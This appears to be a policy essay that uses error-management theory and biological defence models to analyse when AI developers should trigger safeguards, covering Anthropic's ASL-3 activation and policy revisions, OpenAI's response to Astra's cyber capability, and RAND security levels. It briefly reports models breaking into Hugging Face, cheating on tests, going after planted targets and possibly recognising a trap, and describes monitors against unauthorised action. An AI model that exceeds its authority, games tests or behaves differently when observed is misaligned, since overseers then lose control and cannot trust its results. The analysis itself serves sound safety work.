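Cyber evaluations provide the best cues. The tasks have clear outcomes, testers can repeat them cheaply, and the main known cause of missed capabilities is too little computing power, which money can largely fix. These evaluations have also detected real changes. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above its earlier trend, though it could not tell whether they marked a single jump or the start of faster progress. OpenAI later placed Astra at the Critical level based on its own testing. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave evidence, independent of any test score, that models could do serious cyber harm.

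The cyber tests are becoming too easy for the most capable models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the suite can no longer measure how much further their abilities extend. A developer can use it to detect that a model has become dangerous, but it is much less useful for comparing two very capable models. AISI's simulated networks are harder, but Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps in one of them, The Last Ones.

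Cues for automated research are much less reliable. The tests are software tasks, so they have the same ceiling, and models can also cheat on them. They also measure the relevant threshold less directly, because speeding up a whole research programme takes more than completing separate tasks. SmarterX, a company that writes about AI in business, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy. In one, which involves making low-level code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold mark that represented 40 hours of human work. SmarterX also quotes Anthropic as saying that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

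Such judgements are open to dispute. Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026), which had access to some unpublished material, replied in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument does not show that the risk was high. In this area, a developer can also watch whether its own research projects are speeding up, which is evidence it lacks in other areas. But it will see the change only after it has started using the model.

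Evaluations of frontier models are least reliable as cues in biology. Written tests probably exaggerate how much a model helps novices, while a small trial with inexperienced users could easily miss a real effect. Developers have released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The tests had not established that the models had this capability, so that response depends on how a developer treats uncertainty.

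The higher biological threshold, for novel weapons, is no easier to test. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion, notes that it depends on evaluations requiring extensive human work. The newest automated test the reviewers know of for this threshold dates from May 2026. Tests that need skilled people are harder to repeat for every new model, and a developer that waits for their results may again learn mainly about a model it has already replaced.

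## Where to set the trigger when the cue is uncertain

Developers often can't tell from testing whether a model is dangerous, but they must still decide whether to switch on the safeguards. How likely the danger must be before they act depends on how bad it would be to leave a dangerous model without safeguards, compared with applying them to a safe one.

### The smoke-detector principle

Engineers make smoke detectors sensitive and accept many false alarms, because an alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance but a missed fire can kill people. Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, called this the smoke-detector principle and used it to explain why people so often vomit, cough or feel anxious when nothing threatens them. An unnecessary response does little harm compared with missing a real infection or predator. Nesse also pointed out that doctors can usually suppress these responses safely,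 because most are false alarms. That makes it easy to overlook the rare patient who needs the response. A developer whose safeguards have never stopped a real attack could likewise overlook the rare case in which they are needed.

Error management theory expresses the principle mathematically. *Error management in plant allocation to herbivore defense* (Orrock, Sih and colleagues, 2015) applies it to plants, which may detect chemicals from a damaged neighbour even when the insects will not attack them next. The paper proposes predictions without testing them, but the arithmetic holds for any defender.

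Let *p* be the probability of danger, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *H* the cost of a miss. Switching the defence on has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it is a waste only if there is no danger. Leaving it off has an expected cost of *pH*. Switching it on is therefore better when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the trigger is a probability of 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the trigger is 1%. A developer that acted whenever the probability was just above 1% would be wrong about 99 times for every time it was right, but would still lose less than by waiting for better evidence.

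*C* and *H* are the extra costs of making the wrong choice. If safeguards cost *c* whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent a loss of *L* if it is, then *C* is *c* and *H* is *L* − *c*. The trigger is then *c*/*L*.

Orrock and colleagues express the rule in terms of the strength of the cue. A plant should defend itself when the cue it detects is sufficiently more likely under attack than in safety. If correct responses count as zero, the likelihood under attack divided by the likelihood in safety must be at least

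(probability of safety ÷ probability of attack) × (*C*/*H*).

They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves. The cue has an average strength of 4 in safety and 6 under attack, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases, and attack and safety are equally likely. Applying the rule to these curves gives the following results, of which the last row goes beyond the range of costs in their example:

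| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Cue strength that triggers the defence | Safe plants that defend themselves | Attacked plants that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 96% | 0.3% |
| 99 | Below zero | Over 99.99% | Fewer than one in a million |

If a cue cannot be weaker than zero, a plant in the last row should defend itself whether or not it detects anything, which makes its defence constitutive rather than inducible.

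The cue becomes useful again if attacks are rare. Suppose a miss is still 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but only one plant in a hundred faces an attack. The two effects cancel, and the trigger returns to a cue strength of 5.0. About 98% of the plants that defend themselves then do so unnecessarily, but no other trigger would do better on average.

A sharper cue also helps. Suppose its average strength under attack were 12, and attack and safety were again equally likely. If missing an attack were still 99 times as harmful as defending needlessly, the plant would defend itself in only 20% of safe cases and miss fewer than one attack in a thousand. Better evaluations could similarly spare a developer many unnecessary safeguards without exposing anyone to much more danger.

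### When no test result would change the decision

For a catastrophic risk, the trigger can be so low that a weak test has no effect on the decision. Suppose the developer's trigger is a 1% probability that its model is dangerous, and it estimates that probability at 20% before running the saturated biology test, which 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass. A pass raises the probability to about 22%, and a failure lowers it to about 2.4%. The safeguards should be on in either case, so the developer has no reason to wait for the result.

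The developer could still use the test to decide whether to adopt a more burdensome measure with a higher trigger. It could also run a better test later to see whether it can relax the safeguards. Orrock and colleagues similarly expect plants to evolve constitutive defences when no information predicts the first attack.

But uncertainty does not always favour constant defence. In *The role of uncertainty and negative feedback loops in the evolution of induced immune defenses*, Asgari, Stewart and Meisel (2024) modelled how fruit flies detect gut bacteria and produce small proteins that kill them. They simulated flies moving at random over a grid of bacterial colonies, and compared this inducible response with a defence that always produced the same amount of these proteins.

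The inducible response usually did better when colonies were clustered and their density was low or intermediate, so that long quiet periods alternated with bursts of exposure. Constant defence did better when encounters were frequent and, in most simulations, when the bacteria multiplied quickly. These results agree with Harvell's condition that attacks be intermittent and unpredictable.

Asgari and colleagues selected only environments in which constant defence was better for flies, then assumed that each fly split its time equally among several of them. Their most surprising result was that the inducible response usually won once there were more than two or three environments. A fixed defence has to be set at one level, which is too weak in some environments and wasteful in others. The inducible response's advantage shrank as the flies spent more of their time in one environment, and disappeared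 when they spent nearly all of it there.

The uncertainty in this model is about when a fly will meet bacteria. The cue is dependable because multiplying bacteria release fragments of their cell walls, which the fly's receptors bind. A developer has the opposite problem, since it knows it has built a new AI model but cannot tell what the test results mean. Uncertainty about the timing of an attack is a reason to wait for a good cue, but the rule favours acting early when the cue is doubtful and a miss would be catastrophic.

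The model is also of little use for understanding catastrophes. In its main version, one unit of immune protein reduces fitness as much as one unit of bacteria, and in the variations one reduces it twice as much as the other. No version includes a miss that is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. The result about several environments may still be useful to a developer whose AI models differ widely in capability, because a single level of protection would be excessive for some and inadequate for others.

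### Halting development and other expensive responses

The trigger depends on the ratio between *H* and the harm that a needless response would do, so a large *H* does not by itself justify ending AI development at any probability above zero. A needless halt could also do great harm, for example by delaying a medical treatment. In addition, *H* includes only the harm that a response would prevent. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model a month later, one developer's halt would prevent little, but a halt by every developer might prevent a great deal.

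How much a halt would add also depends on the other safeguards in place. Suppose an unprotected dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000, and a developer can take three measures. The figures are illustrative, and the cost of each measure applies whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it prevents if the model is dangerous | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 2 | 600 | 0.3% |
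| Stronger security | 20 | A further 300 | 6.7% |
| Halting work and withdrawing the model, with the other two in place | 90 | The last 100 | 90% |
| Halting work and withdrawing the model, with nothing else in place | 90 | All 1,000 | 9% |

A developer with good classifiers and security would need to be almost certain of the danger before halting, while one with no safeguards should halt at a 9% probability of danger. Inexpensive measures are therefore valuable partly because they let a developer wait for better evidence before taking drastic ones.

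This argument depends on accurate estimates of how well the safeguards work. If the classifiers and the security together prevented a loss of 500 instead of 900, the trigger for a halt would fall from 90% to 18%. A developer that overrates its safeguards will therefore be too slow to halt.

Plants appear to stagger their defences in this way. *Cutting the defense budget* (Bass, 2025) describes experiments by Wan and colleagues on common ragweed. Wan's team expected the plant to use its less resource-intensive defences early and to keep the more resource-intensive ones until insects had done serious damage.

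The team grew plants in a garden without herbivores and checked whether those with more of a given defence were smaller. Plants with more hairs, tannins or lignin were smaller, which suggests that these defences use up resources needed for growth. The team found no such link for three small molecules that act as toxins or interfere with an insect's metabolism. They then exposed plants to different amounts of feeding by 12 species of herbivore. Levels of the three small molecules rose steadily with the damage, while hairs, tannins and lignin increased only after the damage passed about 40%.

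Bass suggests that the first line of defence may be enough to repel many insects, so that the plant never has to spend resources on the second. The experiment had to cover a range of damage to reveal this. The team could have concluded that the resource-intensive defences were fixed if it had compared only undamaged and lightly damaged plants.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The team measured damage in only one population, and other costs of defence can go unnoticed in a sheltered garden. The team also left out the main herbivore in the field, a leaf beetle that has probably influenced the evolution of ragweed's defences more than the insects it tested.

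A more basic limit of the comparison with AI is that ragweed can survive substantial damage and use it as a cue for stronger defences, whereas a developer cannot wait for a pandemic to do substantial damage before strengthening its safeguards. The developer has to scale its response to the probability and severity of the danger, as estimated from its tests and forecasts. It also needs to build the expensive measures before it reaches the trigger, because most of them take far longer to prepare than a plant takes to produce tannins.

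Some policies do grade their responses. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model just below a threshold did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training until they were in place. Training could normally continue until a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last full round of tests. The officer could set a lower limit for a model just below the threshold, so that training could continue with less risk of crossing it without safeguards.

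### The activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline was what such people could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023.

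The policy in force required Anthropic to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even if people later improved it with widely available techniques. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period before any model was demonstrably close to the threshold. This is an error-management rule because it treats doubt as a reason to defend, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough.

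Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work. It was better at tasks about acquiring viruses and at using tools, and it behaved more worryingly when experts tried to extract dangerous help. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. None of this showed that a novice could build a weapon with it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, saying of someone trying to synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

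The decision to prepare the safeguards came before these results. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on some of the weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they became mandatory, and to start finding and fixing their faults. The first cue was therefore the trend across models, which the tests of Opus 4 reinforced.

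Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the activation as a choice that the policy allowed, since a company may apply a higher standard than it is sure it needs. But it also notes that the policy required the higher standard for any model Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so the safeguards were no longer optional once Anthropic could not rule out the need for them.

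The new deployment safeguards centred on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Their main targets were universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's protections, and long exchanges that could guide someone through a whole weapons project. Anthropic did not design them to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the formula for sarin. It also introduced:

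- slower monitoring of past conversations, to find attacks that the real-time classifiers had missed;
- payments to researchers who reported universal jailbreaks, and searches of public forums and black markets for jailbreaks already in circulation;
- retraining of the classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks within days or weeks;
- exemptions from some blocks for organisations that it had vetted.

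Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically. Company devices would run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are very large files, so this limit gives the security team more time to notice a theft. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the bottom of the policy's expected range of 5–10%.

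These choices reduced the harm a false alarm would do. The classifiers targeted a narrow range of content and required only moderate extra computing, the exemptions protected some legitimate research, and the security controls would be useful even if Opus 4 could not help anyone make a weapon. There was a strong case for acting without a firm finding because a miss could contribute to a biological attack.

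The activation also shows that the cue still mattered. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lower ASL-2 standard, because its more modest improvements over Sonnet 3.7 did not bring it close to the threshold. With a trigger close to zero, the company would have applied the stricter safeguards to both models.

It is harder to judge whether Sonnet 4 was on the safe side. If tests cannot show that the stronger model is dangerous, they may not be good enough to clear a slightly weaker one. Anthropic gave no probability for either model, so outsiders cannot check its decisions against a trigger such as 1%. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 0.1% chance to one evaluator and a 20% chance to another.

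Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return the model to ASL-2 if it proved below the threshold. It kept improving the ASL-3 safeguards instead. Orrock and colleagues note that plants, too, are quick to raise their defences and slow to relax them. They argue that one attack makes another more likely, so a plant that relaxes too soon risks serious damage from the next attack. A developer has a similar reason for caution, because its next model will probably be more capable.

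For automated research, Anthropic went further and stopped making part of its response depend on whether a model was judged to have crossed the threshold. Its policy required a written case on the risks of misaligned behaviour once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached that level, so it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Writing a report is a small burden compared with the harm of failing to notice that a model is undermining its developer's work, so it makes sense to require one every time.

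### Changing the rule as it comes due

When a defence becomes inconvenient, a company can change its trigger or weaken the required defence by amending a document. An organism cannot raise its own trigger in response to such inconvenience. Natural selection can change triggers over many generations, through the deaths of individuals that respond too late.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it first had to apply it. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4. The trigger stayed the same, but the standard covered fewer potential thieves. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have continuous access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

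Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that stolen weights contribute little to the danger from amateurs seeking weapons, and that the risks from a model able to replace an entry-level researcher do not depend on theft. The standard also left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. In the policy, Anthropic justified excluding them by saying that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

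The argument about amateurs has some force, since few people who need help with undergraduate biology could also recruit an employee with access to the weights. But a criminal group might steal a model for its commercial value and then sell or leak it, and amateurs could get it that way. The standard still covered outside criminals, but hackers commonly break in through employees' accounts. A company that does not try to stop an employee with access to the weights may therefore find it harder to stop an outsider who has taken over that employee's account.

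The importance of the change depends on how many employees had such access, which Anthropic did not disclose. The standard no longer required the company to withstand sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic said it would keep strengthening its defences against them. Its requirement for a second person's approval also gave some protection against dishonest staff and stolen accounts.

The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the earlier standard and changed it to avoid breaking its policy. But the company may have met the old standard through temporary measures, or noticed that a requirement was impractical only when it prepared to apply it. The public evidence does not settle the matter, which is a weakness in a commitment meant to reassure outsiders.

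Anthropic also changed a promise about the next level of safeguards before it came due. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in its 2023 policy, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, on the grounds that capability thresholds do not naturally form discrete levels. When Opus 4 came out, the policy stated which capabilities would call for ASL-4 but left most of the details of the safeguards to a future update. Anthropic could therefore say that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, even though outsiders could not find out exactly what ASL-4 would require.

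Earlier changes had affected how soon the tests would detect danger. The 2023 policy required evaluations every three months and a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had not designed the evaluations in one area to establish the margin. It extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts. It said that the shorter interval had led staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin. Both explanations are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself, but it would now test less often and without a fixed margin.

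A developer should sometimes change its rule. If classifiers become cheaper, *C* falls, and the developer should lower its trigger and act on weaker evidence. If researchers discover that a capability is less dangerous than they had feared, *H* falls and the trigger should rise. Honest revisions should therefore go in both directions. Zhu found that most material changes weakened or removed a commitment. This suggests that convenience also plays a part but does not prove it, because developers may simply have promised too much when the dangers were remote.

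A company also has an incentive to weaken its rule, because most of the harm from a miss falls on others. If *C* is 1 and *H* is 99 for society, but the company would suffer only a hundredth of the harm, the company's best trigger is about 50% instead of 1%. Competition widens this gap. Orrock and colleagues predict that a plant surrounded by competitors should require a stronger cue, because an unnecessary defence sets it back further. A developer in a close race has a similar reason to wait for stronger evidence, but the race does not reduce the danger to the public.

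Some exceptions are easier to defend because the policy states them in advance. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer created a serious risk for the world by passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Outsiders could at least check whether the stated conditions applied. They have no such conditions to check when a company rewrites a requirement just before it becomes binding.

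One proposed remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment. Developers would ask what they would have promised a few years ago if someone had described today's models to them, and then keep that promise. For example, a commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Supporters argue that models have since done this or come close, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what to do. They add that borderline results should count, because the purpose is to act when a system might be dangerous.

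The proposal counters the tendency to keep redefining danger as whatever the next model will do. But nobody can know what a company would have promised in 2020, so each side can invent the commitment that suits it. Old thresholds can also be wrong. A strict retroactive rule would have preserved Anthropic's original threshold for autonomous replication, which the company later stopped using as a trigger.

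A narrower rule would avoid the guesswork by keeping each model under the policy in force when its training began. Any weakening would apply only to models whose training started later. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its definition of insiders in May 2025, but it would have had to protect Opus 4 to the earlier standard.

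## How long safeguards take after the trigger

Even a well-placed trigger protects nobody until the safeguards are working. The time this takes, the induction delay, has three stages. Detection lasts until the developer has evidence of the dangerous capability. Decision lasts until the developer concludes that the model requires safeguards, and construction lasts until those safeguards are in operation.

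In a young *D. longicephala*, nearly all of the delay is spent growing the crest, which appears two moults after the cue. In AI, the split between testing for a capability and building the safeguard depends on the hazard. OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra led to a finding within days, whereas the results of the laboratory trial with biology novices came out six months after its last session.

### What a delay does to a flexible defence

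An organism that switches between two forms too slowly can do worse than one that keeps the same form. Padilla and Adolph showed this in a 1996 model, in which the important quantity was the delay relative to how fast the environment changed. For example, a crest that takes two days to grow helps against predators that stay for a month, but is useless if they leave after two days.

In *Environmental Tolerance, Heterogeneity, and the Evolution of Reversible Plastic Responses*, Gabriel, Luttbeg and colleagues (2005) point out that this comparison allowed only forms that were each ideal for one environment. In their own model, the forms can also evolve towards a compromise. The prey starts undefended without a predator and stays undefended for a while after one arrives. It then gains its defence and keeps it for a while after the predator leaves. For simplicity, they assume the two delays are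 equally long.

Put the danger at 0 when the predator is away and 1 when it is present. Without a delay, the undefended form should suit a danger of 0 and the defended form a danger of 1. With a delay, their formulas imply that each form should suit the average danger it meets, which is the share of its time that it spends with the predator. If predators are present 30% of the time, the formulas give:

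| Delay after each change, as a share of the whole cycle | Danger the undefended form should suit | Danger the defended form should suit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 21% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At a delay of 21%, the two forms are identical and the organism gains nothing by switching. If the delay is shorter than that but still fairly long, and predators are common, Gabriel and colleagues expect prey to keep an intermediate defence even when no predator is present. They also expect prey to respond quickly when a predator arrives and slowly when it leaves, because prey can be sure a predator is present after one sighting but can't be sure it has gone after one quiet hour.

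In one respect, delay matters less for AI than in the model, because the model's predators leave, whereas a dangerous capability stays. Even a year's delay is therefore a small share of the time a developer will need its safeguards. But the model multiplies fitness across the periods, so a near-total loss during the delay outweighs good results in the rest of the cycle.

### When waiting is deliberate

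Some of the delay may be a choice. Nishimura (2006), in *Inducible plasticity*, asks how long an animal that has already detected a predator should wait before it starts to build a defence. Waiting saves energy, because the animal maintains the defence for less time, but it gives the predator longer to catch undefended prey. Nishimura's animal maximises its chance of surviving to a set date multiplied by the energy it will have left on that date. Its best waiting time is

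1/(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) − *E*/(*c*₂ − *c*₁).

*μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the daily death rates without and with the defence, and *c*₂ − *c*₁ is the extra energy the defence uses per day. *E* is the energy the animal would have left at the end if it started building at once. If the result is negative, the animal should start at once.

The longer a defence takes to build, the less time an animal should wait before starting. Suppose the defence lowers the daily death rate by 0.05 and uses one extra unit of energy a day, and an animal that started at once would finish with 12 units. If the defence takes two days to build, the animal should wait eight days before starting. If it takes six days, the animal should wait only four, and if it takes ten or more, the animal should start at once.

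In this example, the defence is ready on day ten whether it takes two, six or ten days to build. Someone who saw only the finished defence could not tell how much of the delay was necessary. The same is true of a company whose safeguards appear a year after it promised them. The safeguards may have taken a year to build, or staff may have spent ten months of that year on other things.

Nishimura also finds that an animal should wait longer if the predator might leave on its own, and less time if the defence takes much more energy to build than to maintain. Both findings weaken the case for waiting to build a secure data centre, because the capability will not go away and much of the expense comes before anyone uses the building. The formula also assumes that the animal risks its own life by waiting, which a developer does not.

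### The window of exposure

An undefended model is dangerous only if an attacker can reach it, or if the model itself can reach something it could harm. The window of exposure is the part of the induction delay when either is possible. A developer can shorten it by building part of the safeguards in advance, or by keeping the model out of reach until the safeguards work.

Suppose a model acquires a dangerous capability in training on day 0. The developer detects it on day 30 and decides on day 35 that the model needs safeguards. The safeguards would take 60 days to build from nothing, but the developer has already done 20 days' work, so they are ready on day 75. That is 15 days after the planned release on day 60.

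| Attacker | Window if the developer keeps to its plans | Window if it stops the model's use of tools on day 35 and delays release to day 75 |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse the released model | 15 days | None |
| Thieves | 75 days | 75 days |
| The model, acting without authorisation | 75 days | 35 days |

Delaying release prevents public misuse before the safeguards are ready, but thieves could still steal the weights during that time. To shorten the period of exposure to theft, the developer would have to delete the weights, move them offline or finish the security work sooner. The 20 days of advance work shorten this period, which would otherwise last 95 days.

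Disabling tool use limits what the model can do by itself, but the developer can do so only after noticing a reason to. A plan that begins with a test result therefore does not cover the 30 days before detection.

### GPT-6 Astra, from finding to release

OpenAI described its response to Astra's cyber capability in several posts while the work was going on, so outsiders can follow most of it by date.

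| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | After its models break into Hugging Face, OpenAI stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviews each kind of work before letting it resume |
| 6–7 August | OpenAI concludes overnight that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, announces this the next day, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter controls |
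| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run and many other jobs are still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra to selected customers |

Four weeks passed between the finding and the release, and the decision to act took very little of that time. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the decisive results came from evaluations over "the past few days". How long detection took is unknown, because none of OpenAI's posts gives the date Astra first became this capable.

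Four weeks also understates how long the safeguards took to build. OpenAI had already begun to harden its research systems before it made the finding about Astra, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in in July. Counted from July, the work took between one and two months.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the US administration it planned to delay the release. Axios suggests that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI still declined to give a specific release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. AFP reported the first releases two days later.

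#### The evidence

In August OpenAI relied on expert opinion and on preliminary evaluations that showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. By September it had much more evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, the company built a second test from 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In this test, Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

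Experts also directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws, but the verdict still required judgement. OpenAI's main published examples come from one browser and one operating system, whereas one of the two routes to Critical requires working exploits in many hardened systems.

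OpenAI acted on the weaker evidence and imposed the new controls three and a half weeks before the designation. If it had waited, Astra would have spent those weeks in research systems that the company already considered inadequate for it.

#### What existed and what OpenAI built

Much of the defence against misuse was already in place. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch since. It trained its models to refuse harmful requests, screened traffic with classifiers, and searched past activity for abuse. For GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that read a model's internal activity and used automated attackers to find universal jailbreaks. It also monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest.

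The work of July and August mostly extended these defences and hardened the systems around them. OpenAI describes several changes to its research systems:

- stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model;
- network controls that should prevent a single compromised job from reaching the internet;
- fewer shared services, and fewer permissions that stay active when nobody is using them;
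- monitoring of everything Astra did with tools, in place of monitoring that covered only some runs;
- a rule that staff should pause an activity that sets off a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

For the release, OpenAI added monitors that can stop Astra when it appears to exceed its authority while a customer is using it. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk and looked for abuse spread over several conversations.

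The improvement in the model's own behaviour probably took longer. OpenAI credits Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of its training and so must have begun well before August. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with eight different jailbreaks would still have about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals if each attempt were independent, so the classifiers behind them remain important. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did, though that could also be because it recognised the trap.

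OpenAI warned that its quickly deployed safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking. A developer in a hurry can deploy a crude defence that blocks too much and refine it later, which shortens the delay but inconveniences users.

#### Astra's three windows

The public could not misuse Astra before the safeguards were ready, because they had no access to it. Even at release, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. However, if the safeguards work less well than OpenAI believes, public misuse would be possible from the day of release.

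Unauthorised action was possible for longer. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools, so Astra may have had the capability and some unmonitored opportunities to use it. After 7 August, the pause of non-compliant work and the wider monitoring reduced the opportunities for unauthorised action but did not eliminate them, because some training and evaluation continued under the new controls.

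OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for model weights on 7 August, but its September post gives no completion date, so it is unknown how long these safeguards against theft took.

### Safeguards that take years

OpenAI could do so much in a few weeks because the work was mainly software, network settings and staff rules. Defending model weights against the most capable states also requires special buildings and chips. RAND (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to resist, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

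| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, logs of who has access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
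| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the top level, SL5, as an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

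Developers are some way below that. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, and companies do not publish enough to check it.

#### How many years

RAND thought that companies could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them, but that some parts of SL5 might take years. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on interviews with two of the RAND report's authors, estimates that the necessary measures would take five years to put in place. These include isolated research networks and hardware that decrypts the weights without letting the decrypted copy out.

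Later estimates are shorter, though they assume a determined effort. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. Nevo still considered the United States years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. No existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against such attackers. The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which Nevo expects to come with government support.

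Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that aims to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer activate it within six months of choosing to. Their draft standard concentrates on measures that "cannot be retrofitted on short notice" and that developers must therefore begin years ahead. For example, a developer that wants new security features in a chip has to approach the manufacturer early in the chip's design. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of the protection the standard calls for, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks.

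The standard also changes how researchers work, which is another reason nobody could impose it overnight. It confines the weights to enclaves, each inside one building, and physically limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and that they do not yet know how to reconcile the restrictions with such training.

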